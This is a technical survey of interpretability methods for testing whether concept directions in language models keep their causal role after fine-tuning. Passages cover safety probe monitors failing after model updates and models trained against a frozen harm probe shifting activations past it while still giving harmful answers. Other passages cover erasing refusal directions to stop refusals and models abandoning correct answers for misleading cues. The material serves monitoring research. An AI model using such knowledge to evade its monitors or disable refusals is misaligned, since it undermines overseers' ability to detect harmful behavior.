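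MAS gives its map less freedom, but still a lot for a yes-or-no concept. A rotation can turn any direction into any other, and a scaling factor can match the distance between two values. If the variable takes only two values and occupies one direction in each model, successful swaps between the models may add little to two successful refit tests. In the illustration, MAS can match u in the original model with w in (a) and score 100% on all four combinations. This supports the claim that another direction has taken over the role, but it doesn't show that u has kept it. A variable with many values, like the counts in Grant's experiment, is a harder test because the values have to be arranged the same way in both models.

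Researchers can limit what the map contributes. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires the map to be flexible enough for non-trivial matches without giving the combined network more capacity than its two halves have together. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes a map trained to make the receiver perform well from one fitted directly to the receiver's activations. Direct fitting suits fine-tuning because both models can run on the same text. An experimenter could fit a rotation on ordinary text unrelated to the concept, apply it to the old direction, and test the result in the fine-tuned model. If the rotated direction works where the original failed, a general shift of the activation space explains the failure, and the concept probably moved with it.

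Similar activations before and after fine-tuning don't establish that a direction has kept its role, so the swap is still necessary. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), all three pairs of text-generating models had detectably similar representations, but transferring activations changed the generated text as intended in only one pair.

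### When two networks have equivalent interpretations

One can also ask whether two models run the same algorithm without first specifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define an interpretation as a high-level causal model, and its implementations as all the networks it describes under some permitted mapping. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

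Equivalence between two interpretations can be treated as a matter of degree by measuring how far apart their sets of implementations are. The distance between the interpretations is the largest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other, taken in both directions. If it is less than a chosen ε, the interpretations are approximately equivalent. The result depends on which mappings are permitted. With no restriction, the triviality theorem implies that every network can implement every algorithm, so the definition no longer distinguishes between interpretations.

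Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm they call Congruity:

1. Find the components that each model doesn't need for the task, and alter them to make variants with the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, in both directions.
3. Check whether a model is closer to its own variants than to the other model.

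The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and near 1 if they are closer only about half the time, because then the comparison doesn't distinguish the two models.

One test of this method used transformers programmed by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. Another test used the task with Mary and John at the store, for which earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two.

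This answers a different question from the frozen-direction test. A linear map can turn the illustration's original activations into those of (a), (b) or (d), and back again, so linear similarity can't distinguish these cases. That is reasonable for testing whether the models still run the same algorithm. But someone who has built a monitor that reads u, or a tool that edits it, needs to know about u in particular, because two models can have equivalent interpretations even if u no longer has any effect in one of them.

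### The tests in order

The following order puts the checks that could make later ones pointless first.

1. **State the claim.** Fix the high-level model, variable, input pairs, site, output measure and passing score before looking at the fine-tuned model. Include a graded measure, such as a difference in logits.
2. **Test the original model.** Swap and erase the direction there, and compare it with whole-state patching and random directions. If it fails, there is no role to compare. Repeat the search from several random starts.
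3. **Test the fine-tuned model's behavior** on the same inputs, and choose the pairs that both models handle.
4. **Patch the whole state** at the site in the fine-tuned model. If this no longer has the predicted effect on pairs that differ only in the concept, a single direction there probably has no natural effect either.
5. **Run the frozen-direction test.** Record the probe's accuracy, the success of swaps, how often the output changes at all, the share of the whole-state effect, and the accuracy after erasure.
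6. **Run the refit test** with the same method, data and number of attempts as in the original model. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) sets a good example by reporting a learned subspace's effect only as the margin above a random subspace and above what a cruder swap already achieves.
7. **Erase the refitted direction,** and then both directions together. Check each time what the old probe can still read and what the model can still do.
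8. **Swap values between the models** along the old direction, without a learned map, in both directions. If the scales differ, add a map fitted on unrelated text.
9. **Repeat the main tests on a different kind of input,** since the role may have survived only in some contexts.

The table lists the conclusions that different results support. Each applies only to the site, inputs and output measure tested.

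| Result in the fine-tuned model | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Frozen swaps succeed with about the same share of the effect as before, and swaps between the models succeed both ways | The same direction keeps the role |
| Frozen swaps have a reduced effect, and erasing the old direction does little damage unless the experimenter also erases another | The old direction shares the role, or the role has partly rotated |
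| Frozen swaps have no effect, refitted swaps succeed, and the old probe still works after erasure of the refitted direction | Another direction has taken over, and the old one holds an unused copy |
| Frozen swaps have a small effect, refitted swaps succeed, and the old probe fails after erasure of the refitted direction | The role has rotated to a new direction |
| The probe gets worse, but the output still follows whatever value the direction has | The upstream role has changed and the downstream role has not |
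| The probe still works, and swaps push the output the opposite way | The direction still encodes the concept, but its downstream role is reversed |
| Frozen and refitted swaps fail, and whole-state patching succeeds | The site still matters, but no single direction that the search could find plays the role |
| Whole-state patching fails too | The site no longer plays the role alone, and other sites may play it or compensate |

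Swapping the value on a direction and erasing the direction can give results that seem to disagree. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied a direction that encodes whether a causal claim agrees with common sense. Projecting it out caused a 96.3% drop in a measure of how differently the model treated paired prompts, while projecting out a random direction had almost no effect. Swapping the value on the direction didn't flip the model's yes-or-no answers, but copying the whole state at the same layer corrected more than half of the wrong ones. Such a direction takes part in the internal comparison but doesn't control the answer by itself. An experimenter who finds this pattern after fine-tuning should claim only that much, and should check whether the original model had the same pattern.

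No row of the table is enough to conclude that the role has disappeared from the network. If the fine-tuned model's answers still depend on the concept, something in the model must carry it. If they no longer do, that is stronger evidence that the role has disappeared, but searches at other sites must also fail, using a method that succeeded in the original model. Without that earlier success, a failed search is weak evidence. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probes decoded the carried digit about equally well in both checkpoints, but interventions using DAS rarely controlled it in either. Copying the activations of eight neighboring tokens at layer 27 never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. Since no intervention worked reliably at either checkpoint, these results can't show whether the role survived the training between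 them.

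## What probes and similarity measures show after fine-tuning

Many studies of fine-tuning apply a probe trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one, or measure how similar the two models' activations are, without swapping or erasing anything. These measurements take little compute and show that a concept usually stays readable after fine-tuning, even if its direction has moved a long way. But they cover only the activations, so they can't detect a change in how later layers use them.

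### What each measure compares

In a probe transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on the original model and applies it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, it stays the same if fine-tuning lowers every score by the same amount, even though a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold might then never trigger.

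Researchers use cosine similarity to compare a concept's direction in the base and fine-tuned models, or to compare the two models' activations on the same input. When they compare activations, a component that all activations share can dominate the result. Suppose every activation has the value 10 on one coordinate, and another coordinate encodes a concept as 1 or −1. If fine-tuning reverses the concept's sign, (10, 1) becomes (10, −1), but the cosine similarity between the two is still 99/101, or about 0.98.

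Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. The researcher runs both models on the same inputs, subtracts each model's average activation, and computes the dot product for every pair of inputs. This gives one table of numbers per model, K for the original and L for the fine-tuned one. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change it.

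The next table applies these measures to the small network from the previous section, whose original activation is c u + s v. The last row is for the version in which later layers read u with the opposite sign. The probe accuracy and the swaps use the old direction u in the changed network. The other numbers are comparisons between the changed network and the original.

| Change | Probe accuracy on u | Cosine of the concept's directions | Average cosine of activations | CKA | Successful swaps along u |
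|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Only the copy is read | 100% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0% |
| (b) Both copies are read | 100% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 50% |
| (c) Wrong sign on a quarter | 75% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 75% |
| (d) Rotation by 60° | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Reversed readout | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

(The concept's direction here is the difference between the class averages.)

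Networks (a) and (b) have identical activations, so any measure computed from activations alone has the same value for both. With the reversed readout, every similarity score is perfect even though every swap fails. CKA is lowest in (c), the only case where the later layers still use u exactly as before.

CKA can also fall for reasons that have little to do with function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that CKA depends on how strongly a network scales each feature and on whether it contains duplicate features, which is why the second copy of the concept lowers the score in (a) and (b).

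### When old probes stop working

Some developers use probes as safety monitors, so it matters whether a probe still works after a model update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four monitors were linear probes, trained at six layers to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and applied them after twelve kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 combinations.

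Some updates were quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and the others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Quantization lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Merging the added weights into the original ones, rather than keeping them separate, made almost no difference.

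Across all updates, the privacy monitor had a large drop in 57% of cases and the refusal monitor in 8%. The refusal monitor stayed comparatively stable even when fine-tuning targeted refusals, so a stable probe doesn't show that training left the related behavior unchanged.

In most cases the information was still in the activations after fine-tuning. Duan retrained the probes in 42 cases, and the median retrained probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC. A repair that needed no labels also worked. Duan ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a low bar. The privacy monitor returned almost exactly to its original level.

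*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from a loss of information. Dingeto trained small transformers on stories built from templates, so that it was known exactly which facts an activation could contain. After 1,500 further training steps, the performance of probes for these facts had fallen almost to chance. A map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored it. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the loss, and recovering the rest also required stretching or skewing them.

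A different training objective pulled activations toward versions reconstructed from a text description. Freshly trained probes then failed too, which Dingeto calls representation collapse, but the model still predicted text as well as before. Either it had not needed the probed facts in those activations, or it could still get them from elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

A successful repair shows that both networks hold the information in a form that a linear map can convert, but it does not show that one network's direction has become the other's. Dingeto's maps also worked between networks trained separately from different random starts, in all six pairs tested. Those networks had never shared a direction that training could have preserved.

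Such a map could also carry the old direction over for a swap, as the previous section suggested. Let A be the linear part of the map from the fine-tuned model's activations to the original's, and d the old direction. If A is invertible, an experimenter can convert both activations to the original space, swap along d there, and convert the result back:

h_new = h_b + A⁻¹ d dᵀ A (h_s − h_b)

This swap reads the value with the vector Aᵀd but writes it along A⁻¹d. If A is a rotation, the two vectors are the same. Otherwise they can differ, so an experimenter who used only the repaired probe's own direction might push the activation the wrong way. Neither Duan nor Dingeto ran this swap, and Duan describes the monitor study as behavioral rather than mechanistic.

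### When old probes keep working

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found much more stability after much heavier training. The study used four original models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had an instruction-tuned successor and another distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, fine-tuned on reasoning written by that stronger model. Tsatsos trained probes to separate 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones that use similarly alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

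The original models' probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt absent from the probes' training data. Without retraining, the same probes' AUCs on the successor models differed from these by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the AUCs changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°.

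AUC is not very sensitive to rotation. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° it keeps 87%, which lowers an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. Even at 60°, the AUC would still be 0.77. A swap loses more. If the later layers' readout has rotated too, the swap keeps 75% of its effect at 30° and 25% at 60°, by the cos²θ rule from the previous section.

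In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angle predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, so the probe couldn't detect it. Later layers might still respond to that part, since they can use the activation differently from the probe.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How", and they rotated by comparable amounts. An experimenter who finds that a concept's direction has rotated by 30° should therefore check how far unrelated directions have moved before concluding that training targeted the concept. The cosines also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Without rescaling, a few very large coordinates dominated the cosines, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the data for a single model.

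Duan's refusal monitor used the same set of prompts, XSTest, and was also the most stable of the four. The apparent disagreement between these results and Duan's may have more to do with the concept and the prompts than with the type of training. In both studies, one monitor's result is a poor predictor of another's.

It is also unclear what transferred. On the second set of prompts, the original models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and their AUC advantage over a text-only classifier shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. A probe that partly detects alarming language could transfer well because both models still process that language. Tsatsos did not measure model behavior or run a causal test.

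Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering effects transfer, but between different language models rather than across fine-tuning. They fitted a linear map on neutral text and used it to carry directions from one model to another. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance. In 11 of 12 pairs, the transferred difference between class averages kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probes kept of their performance. The tendency is consistent but not firmly established, since nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. If it also holds across fine-tuning, a successful probe transfer will tend to overstate how much of a direction's influence has survived.

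### How much changes, and where it matters

A high similarity between activations can hide substantial changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, arithmetic, safety and tool use, then compared each copy's activations with the original model's at three layers, using the same held-out text. The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.96.

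Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the active features. For the model trained on logical inference, the cosine between these features was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. The cosine between the raw activations at layer 22 was 0.960.

The two results are compatible because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, which is enough for a concept to change. The autoencoder also removes some of what all activations share and sets weak features to exactly zero, so a small change in an activation can switch a feature on or off.

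The autoencoder was also fitted to the original model and then frozen, so, like a probe, it can become less accurate after fine-tuning. A feature similarity of 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the model's concepts changed. A useful control would be to add random changes of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the similarity falls. Even a real change in the features would not show which of them the later layers use.

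Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared the amount of change in each layer with an estimate of its causal importance. They fully fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets for sentiment, question answering and translation. The representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA similarity was about 0.7 to 0.9. They also measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed.

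The importance of each connection between components was estimated with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of replacing the signal along a connection with the signal from a run on a corrupted input, such as a review with its sentiment words masked. The 400 connections with the highest scores were then checked with real patching. Corrupting them lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

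The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not those whose attention had changed most. A layer can therefore be essential to the task even if fine-tuning hardly changes it, and a large change can be unimportant. Because this result concerns layers and connections in the fine-tuned model, it doesn't show whether any particular direction had the same importance before fine-tuning.

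### When training acts on the probe's own direction

In all of these studies, the probe had no part in the training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes what happens when the probe's score is the training signal. The experimenters wanted to train for less harmful behavior in Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals, and for more honesty in Qwen3-14B.

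At each step, the model writes its own answers, and the probe gives every token a score z = w·h + b, where positive values indicate harm or dishonesty. The probe's part of the loss is the average of

max(0, 1 + z)

so it reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. A second term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original's. The experimenters either froze the probe, kept training it on the same labeled texts as the activations changed, or retrained it from scratch after each step.

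With a frozen probe, the loss went to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless text had both shifted in the same direction, which moved those for harmful text across the probe's fixed boundary. For example, if harmful text scores 2 on average and harmless text −2, a shift of −4 gives −2 and −6. The probe now classifies both as harmless, although their average scores are still 4 apart.

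Probes that the experimenters kept updating rotated by up to about 90°, and the models gave harmful answers much less often. The table shows how well a new linear probe could still detect harmful text in models trained against a single linear probe.

| Probe used in training | Rotation of the probe | Harmful answers | AUC of a new probe, Mistral | AUC of a new probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
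| None (original model) | – | Frequent | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0° | Still frequent | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Up to about 90° | Much rarer | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | Up to about 90° | Much rarer | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Harmfulness was about equally readable whether or not the model's behavior had changed, so no one could have used the last two columns to tell which training had worked.

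Honesty also improved on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.70 or 0.75 with sets of 16 probes. New probes detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on text like that used in training, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, compared with 0.73 for the original model.

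The models' responses became less harmful, but the models almost never refused outright. They often gave the request a harmless meaning or produced broken text, especially Mistral. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish, and a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest in that answer. New probes may therefore still work partly because they detect certain words.

A large angle between probes fitted before and after fine-tuning doesn't by itself establish that the concept moved to a new direction or that the model's behavior now depends on that direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always about 90° apart, so an angle near 90° means only that the two probes have little in common. Probes can also differ a good deal when a concept is readable along many directions. Refitting the probe several times on the unchanged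 original model would show how much of the angle is due to the fitting.

Later layers may still respond to the old direction. In the harmfulness experiments, the probe read layer 19. Its score doesn't depend on later layers, so the probe's part of the loss could not change them directly. They could change only through the term that protects ordinary text. The training may therefore have changed mainly what the earlier layers write and left much of the direction's downstream role in place. A swap could check this, but the experimenters didn't run one. Afterwards, they removed only a direction associated with refusals, not the probe's own.

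A model can also learn to keep a concept readable without using it. In a further experiment, Dingeto added linear classifiers to a model during training and rewarded it when they could read chosen content from its activations. In Pythia-160M, independent probes could then tell which of 64 common words had appeared recently, with an AUC of at least 0.97, compared with about 0.78 without this training. But Dingeto reports that such content can be inert, since patching the activation changed behavior by only about 0.003. When ordinary training continued without the added classifiers, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps.

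### The swap that would test the refitted direction

For the honesty experiment, a direct test would start with pairs of prompts that ask the same question, one with pressure to lie and one without. The experimenter would keep the pairs where the fine-tuned model lies under pressure and otherwise tells the truth. In the truthful run, the experimenter would then replace the value along the refitted direction with the value from the lying run. If the direction controls the answer, the model should now lie. The experimenter would repeat this with the original probe's direction in both models, and make the usual comparisons with whole-state patching and random directions.

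The honesty training used probes at layers 20 to 35, so the experimenter should swap at all of these layers together as well as one at a time. After a swap at only one layer, a later layer might restore the value from other information. The table of conclusions in the previous section covers the main outcomes. For example, if the old direction still has its effect, that would support the idea that training mainly changed what the earlier layers write.

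A failed swap along the probe's direction would not show that the representation has no functional role, because a direction that predicts a property accurately can still be a poor one to intervene on. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later activations. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but they steered the models substantially better. The experimenter should therefore also try swaps along a restricted probe's direction and along the difference between the class averages.

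Erasing only the refitted direction is not enough to test whether the model needs the information it encodes. In experiments on single models, *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that a new probe recovered the original accuracy after this removal in every case. Iterative nullspace projection, with random subspaces of the same size as a control, then showed that most of the task performance depended on representations that had looked unimportant when only one direction was removed. After probe-guided training, the same procedure would show whether the model's honesty depends on the information that new probes can still read.

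## What intervention studies of fine-tuned models have found

Several research groups have intervened on language models before and after further training, some on a direction and others on attention heads, MLP units or groups of layers. Heads are easier to compare across training because a head stays in the same place in the network, while a direction can rotate. But a head can keep its function and start writing its result along a different direction, so a finding about heads doesn't show what happened to any direction.

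### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied why training a model on arithmetic makes it better at an unrelated task, remembering which object is in which box. Each prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, for example "The apple is in box F", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". They compared the original Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA, while FLoat's updated all the model's weights.

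The experimenters used path patching, which replaces only the signal that travels from one component to another, to search for the attention heads that matter in the original model. Pruning left 72 heads. They then replaced the output of every head outside this set with its average and measured how often the model still gave the right object. They repeated this test in the fine-tuned models, keeping the same 72 heads as the circuit rather than searching for a new one.

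| Model | Further training | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets with the same number of heads at each token position scored 1% at most, so the 72 heads clearly matter in all four models. But the last column overstates how complete the old circuit is. Arithmetic training raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points but the 72 heads' accuracy by only 6 or 7, so more than half of the improvement depends on other heads. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

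To find out what the heads do, the experimenters learned which heads' outputs to swap between two prompts so that the answer would change in a predicted way. Suppose the base prompt asks about the box listed first and the source prompt about the box listed third. If a group of heads carries the position of the right object, replacing its outputs on the base prompt with those from the source prompt should make the model name the third object in the base prompt, which is not the right answer to either prompt. Two groups carried the position, and another used it to retrieve the object. The role of a fourth group remained unclear. The heads chosen in the original model had the same roles in the fine-tuned models.

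This left open why the fine-tuned models do better. To locate the improvement, Prakash's group introduced cross-model activation patching. It resembles an interchange intervention, but the new value comes from another model instead of another input:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and record the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the original model on the same prompt and overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the recorded ones.
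3. Let the later layers finish, and compare the accuracy with that of each model on its own.

Patching the fine-tuned model's outputs into the original model at the heads that fetch the object raised the original model's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised its accuracy. If fine-tuning had changed how these heads encode their outputs, the original model's later layers would have been unable to use them.

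The fetching heads are weaker evidence of where the improvement arises than the position heads, which act earlier. The fetching heads' output nearly amounts to the answer, so copying it from a model that is right 82% of the time mostly imports that model's answers, much as swapping the total does in the addition task. Prakash and colleagues patched only from the fine-tuned models to the original, so they didn't test whether the fine-tuned models' later layers can still use the original's values. A head's output also has many dimensions, and the experiment can't show which directions in it produce the effect.

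### Truth transfers better than refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested directions. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models derived from it: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a model from the Tulu 3 project that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers.

For truth, they showed each model four statements labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and asked it to label another. They took the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, at the last token of the prompt, and added or subtracted this vector to change the label. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, they measured the effect as

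(D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

This is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes certain that the statements are true. The formula for true statements is the mirror image of this one.

Each direction was derived from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. In the two post-trained models, each model's own direction had an effect of 0.62 to 0.91, depending on the set. The original model's direction, unadjusted, had an effect of 0.66 to 0.92, always within 0.04 of the model's own. A probe from the original model also detected truth in the post-trained models about as accurately as a new probe did.

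This is good evidence that the old vector can still change the answer, but the vector may have less to do with truth than its name suggests. At the last token, the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the difference between the averages probably includes whatever makes one of those words more likely. A direction that only makes the word "TRUE" more likely could transfer between related models even if they processed truth differently. An experimenter could check this with arbitrary labels, using "A" to mean true in half of the prompts and false in the other half.

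To find a direction for refusal, Du's group computed the difference between average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at every layer and token position, and kept the most effective one. They then erased this direction to prevent refusals of harmful prompts, or added it to cause refusals of harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of 100 test prompts that each model refused.

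| Model | Direction used | Harmful prompts, after erasure | Harmless prompts, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 21 | 1 |
| Original | Its own | 17 | 59 |
| SFT | None | 99 | 1 |
| SFT | Its own | 79 | 100 |
| SFT | Original's | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | None | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Its own | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | SFT model's | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Original's | 95 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the original one transfers poorly. I would split that conclusion in two.

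Erasing the original model's direction barely changed how often that model refused (21% against 17%), so the direction had little role in refusals even before fine-tuning. Erasing it after fine-tuning also failed to prevent refusals, but this doesn't show that its role changed.

Adding the direction had more mixed results. It made the original model refuse 59% of harmless prompts, the SFT model 85% and the Instruct model 8%. The direction therefore still caused refusals after one kind of post-training but rarely did after another. The 8% is hard to interpret because the experimenters added the vector at its original length. If the Instruct model has larger activations, or needs a larger change to them before it refuses, a longer vector in the same direction might work.

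The SFT model's refusal direction worked well in the Instruct model, although neither model was derived from the other. Two separate post-training runs seem to have produced overlapping refusal directions, either because both built on something in the original model or because their training data had similar effects.

Du's group also swapped whole activations, both within each model and between models. They used pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied the activation from the true statement into a run on the false one, at one token and layer at a time. The swaps within each model showed which tokens and layers matter, and the resulting maps for the original and Instruct models had correlations of 0.98 or higher. Between models, activations from the original almost always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained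 models often failed in the original. The post-trained models can apparently still use the original's representations but have also developed new ones. Because these swaps copied the whole activation, they don't show whether the truth direction was responsible.

### Changed behavior around unchanged weights

A part of a network can remain intact while its effect on behavior disappears. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a case in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They worked with single MLP units. Each unit has a key vector k, which determines how strongly the residual stream x activates it, and a value vector v, which it adds to the stream:

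MLP output = Σ σ(x·k) v, summed over all units

Here σ is a function that lets large positive inputs through and turns negative ones into values close to 0.

Lee et al. (2024) trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and selected the 128 value vectors most similar to its direction. Many of these vectors promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

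Training the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other, reduced toxicity to 0.208. Every set of weights, including the toxic keys and values, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic units became less active because many small changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the toxic keys.

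Most of the value vectors in these earlier layers had shifted in the opposite direction to the stream. The directions differ because most units are inactive at any moment, and an inactive unit in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of whatever its value vector adds.

Lee and colleagues tested the account by multiplying the keys of seven toxic units by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO. The value vectors had kept their downstream role, but their upstream role had changed because the usual prompts now activated them less strongly.

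The test shows that these units can still produce toxic text. It doesn't show how much of the drop in toxicity came from their lower activity, since a tenfold increase is very different from any change DPO made, and other units changed too. To measure that share, an experimenter could set the toxic units in the original model to their activations after DPO and see how much toxicity falls.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied the opposite situation, in which training restores a behavior that an edit had removed. They built the erasure of a refusal direction d into the weights themselves. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

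W_new = W − d dᵀW

so the matrix can no longer write anything along d. They made this edit in three Llama models and a weaker version of it in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. On average, the five models refused 90% of harmful prompts before the edit and 6% after it.

All the weights of the edited models were then fine-tuned on ordinary data. After SFT on a general instruction dataset, of which only about 0.1% was refusals, the models again refused 61% of requests. After reinforcement learning, they refused only 7%. These two results can't be used to compare the training methods, because the data and settings also differed. The results after SFT varied widely between models, with Llama-3-8B keeping 56% of the edit's effect and SOLAR keeping none.

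Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and the recovery of the old writing strength did not correlate significantly with the recovery of the behavior. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models must have recovered through other pathways. They suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal, but they did not test this by erasing the direction again.

One of their own measurements is a reason to run that test. Fine-tuning changed the weights that write along d about 2.9 times as much as those that write along a random direction, but in a pattern nearly unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The models might therefore have begun to write a new refusal signal along the old direction, from different inputs. This is unlikely, because the restored weights had less than 2% of the lost strength. But a small weight can carry a useful signal if its input is strong, so the weights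 alone can't rule it out. If erasing d again left refusals unchanged, that would support the explanation that refusals use other pathways, and a refit test could then look for the replacement.

### Cue-following heads and the layers before them

Models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, investigated whether post-training creates the mechanism behind this. They used multiple-choice questions and four types of misleading cue, including a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

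The first experiment reset the outputs of individual attention heads to the values they have without the cue. In three models, resetting the eight most effective heads together undid 69% to 92% of the answer switches, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. The same few heads were effective for all four types of cue.

Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the post-trained model left it following cues about as often as before, so the difference between the models doesn't lie in these weights. The query weights help determine which tokens a head attends to, and the output weights help determine what it outputs. The copied heads still received input from the post-trained model's other layers, so the experiment doesn't rule out changes elsewhere.

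In plain text, where both pretrained and post-trained models can do the task, post-training significantly lowered cue-following in four of six models and raised it in only one. In a chat format, post-training wrongly appears to add this bias, because most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers to abandon.

Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in a chat format as often as the full SFT model. Intervening on the eight heads found in Meta's Instruct model undid 54% to 73% of the cases where the fine-tuned model switched to follow a cue, so this small amount of training apparently led the model to use existing heads.

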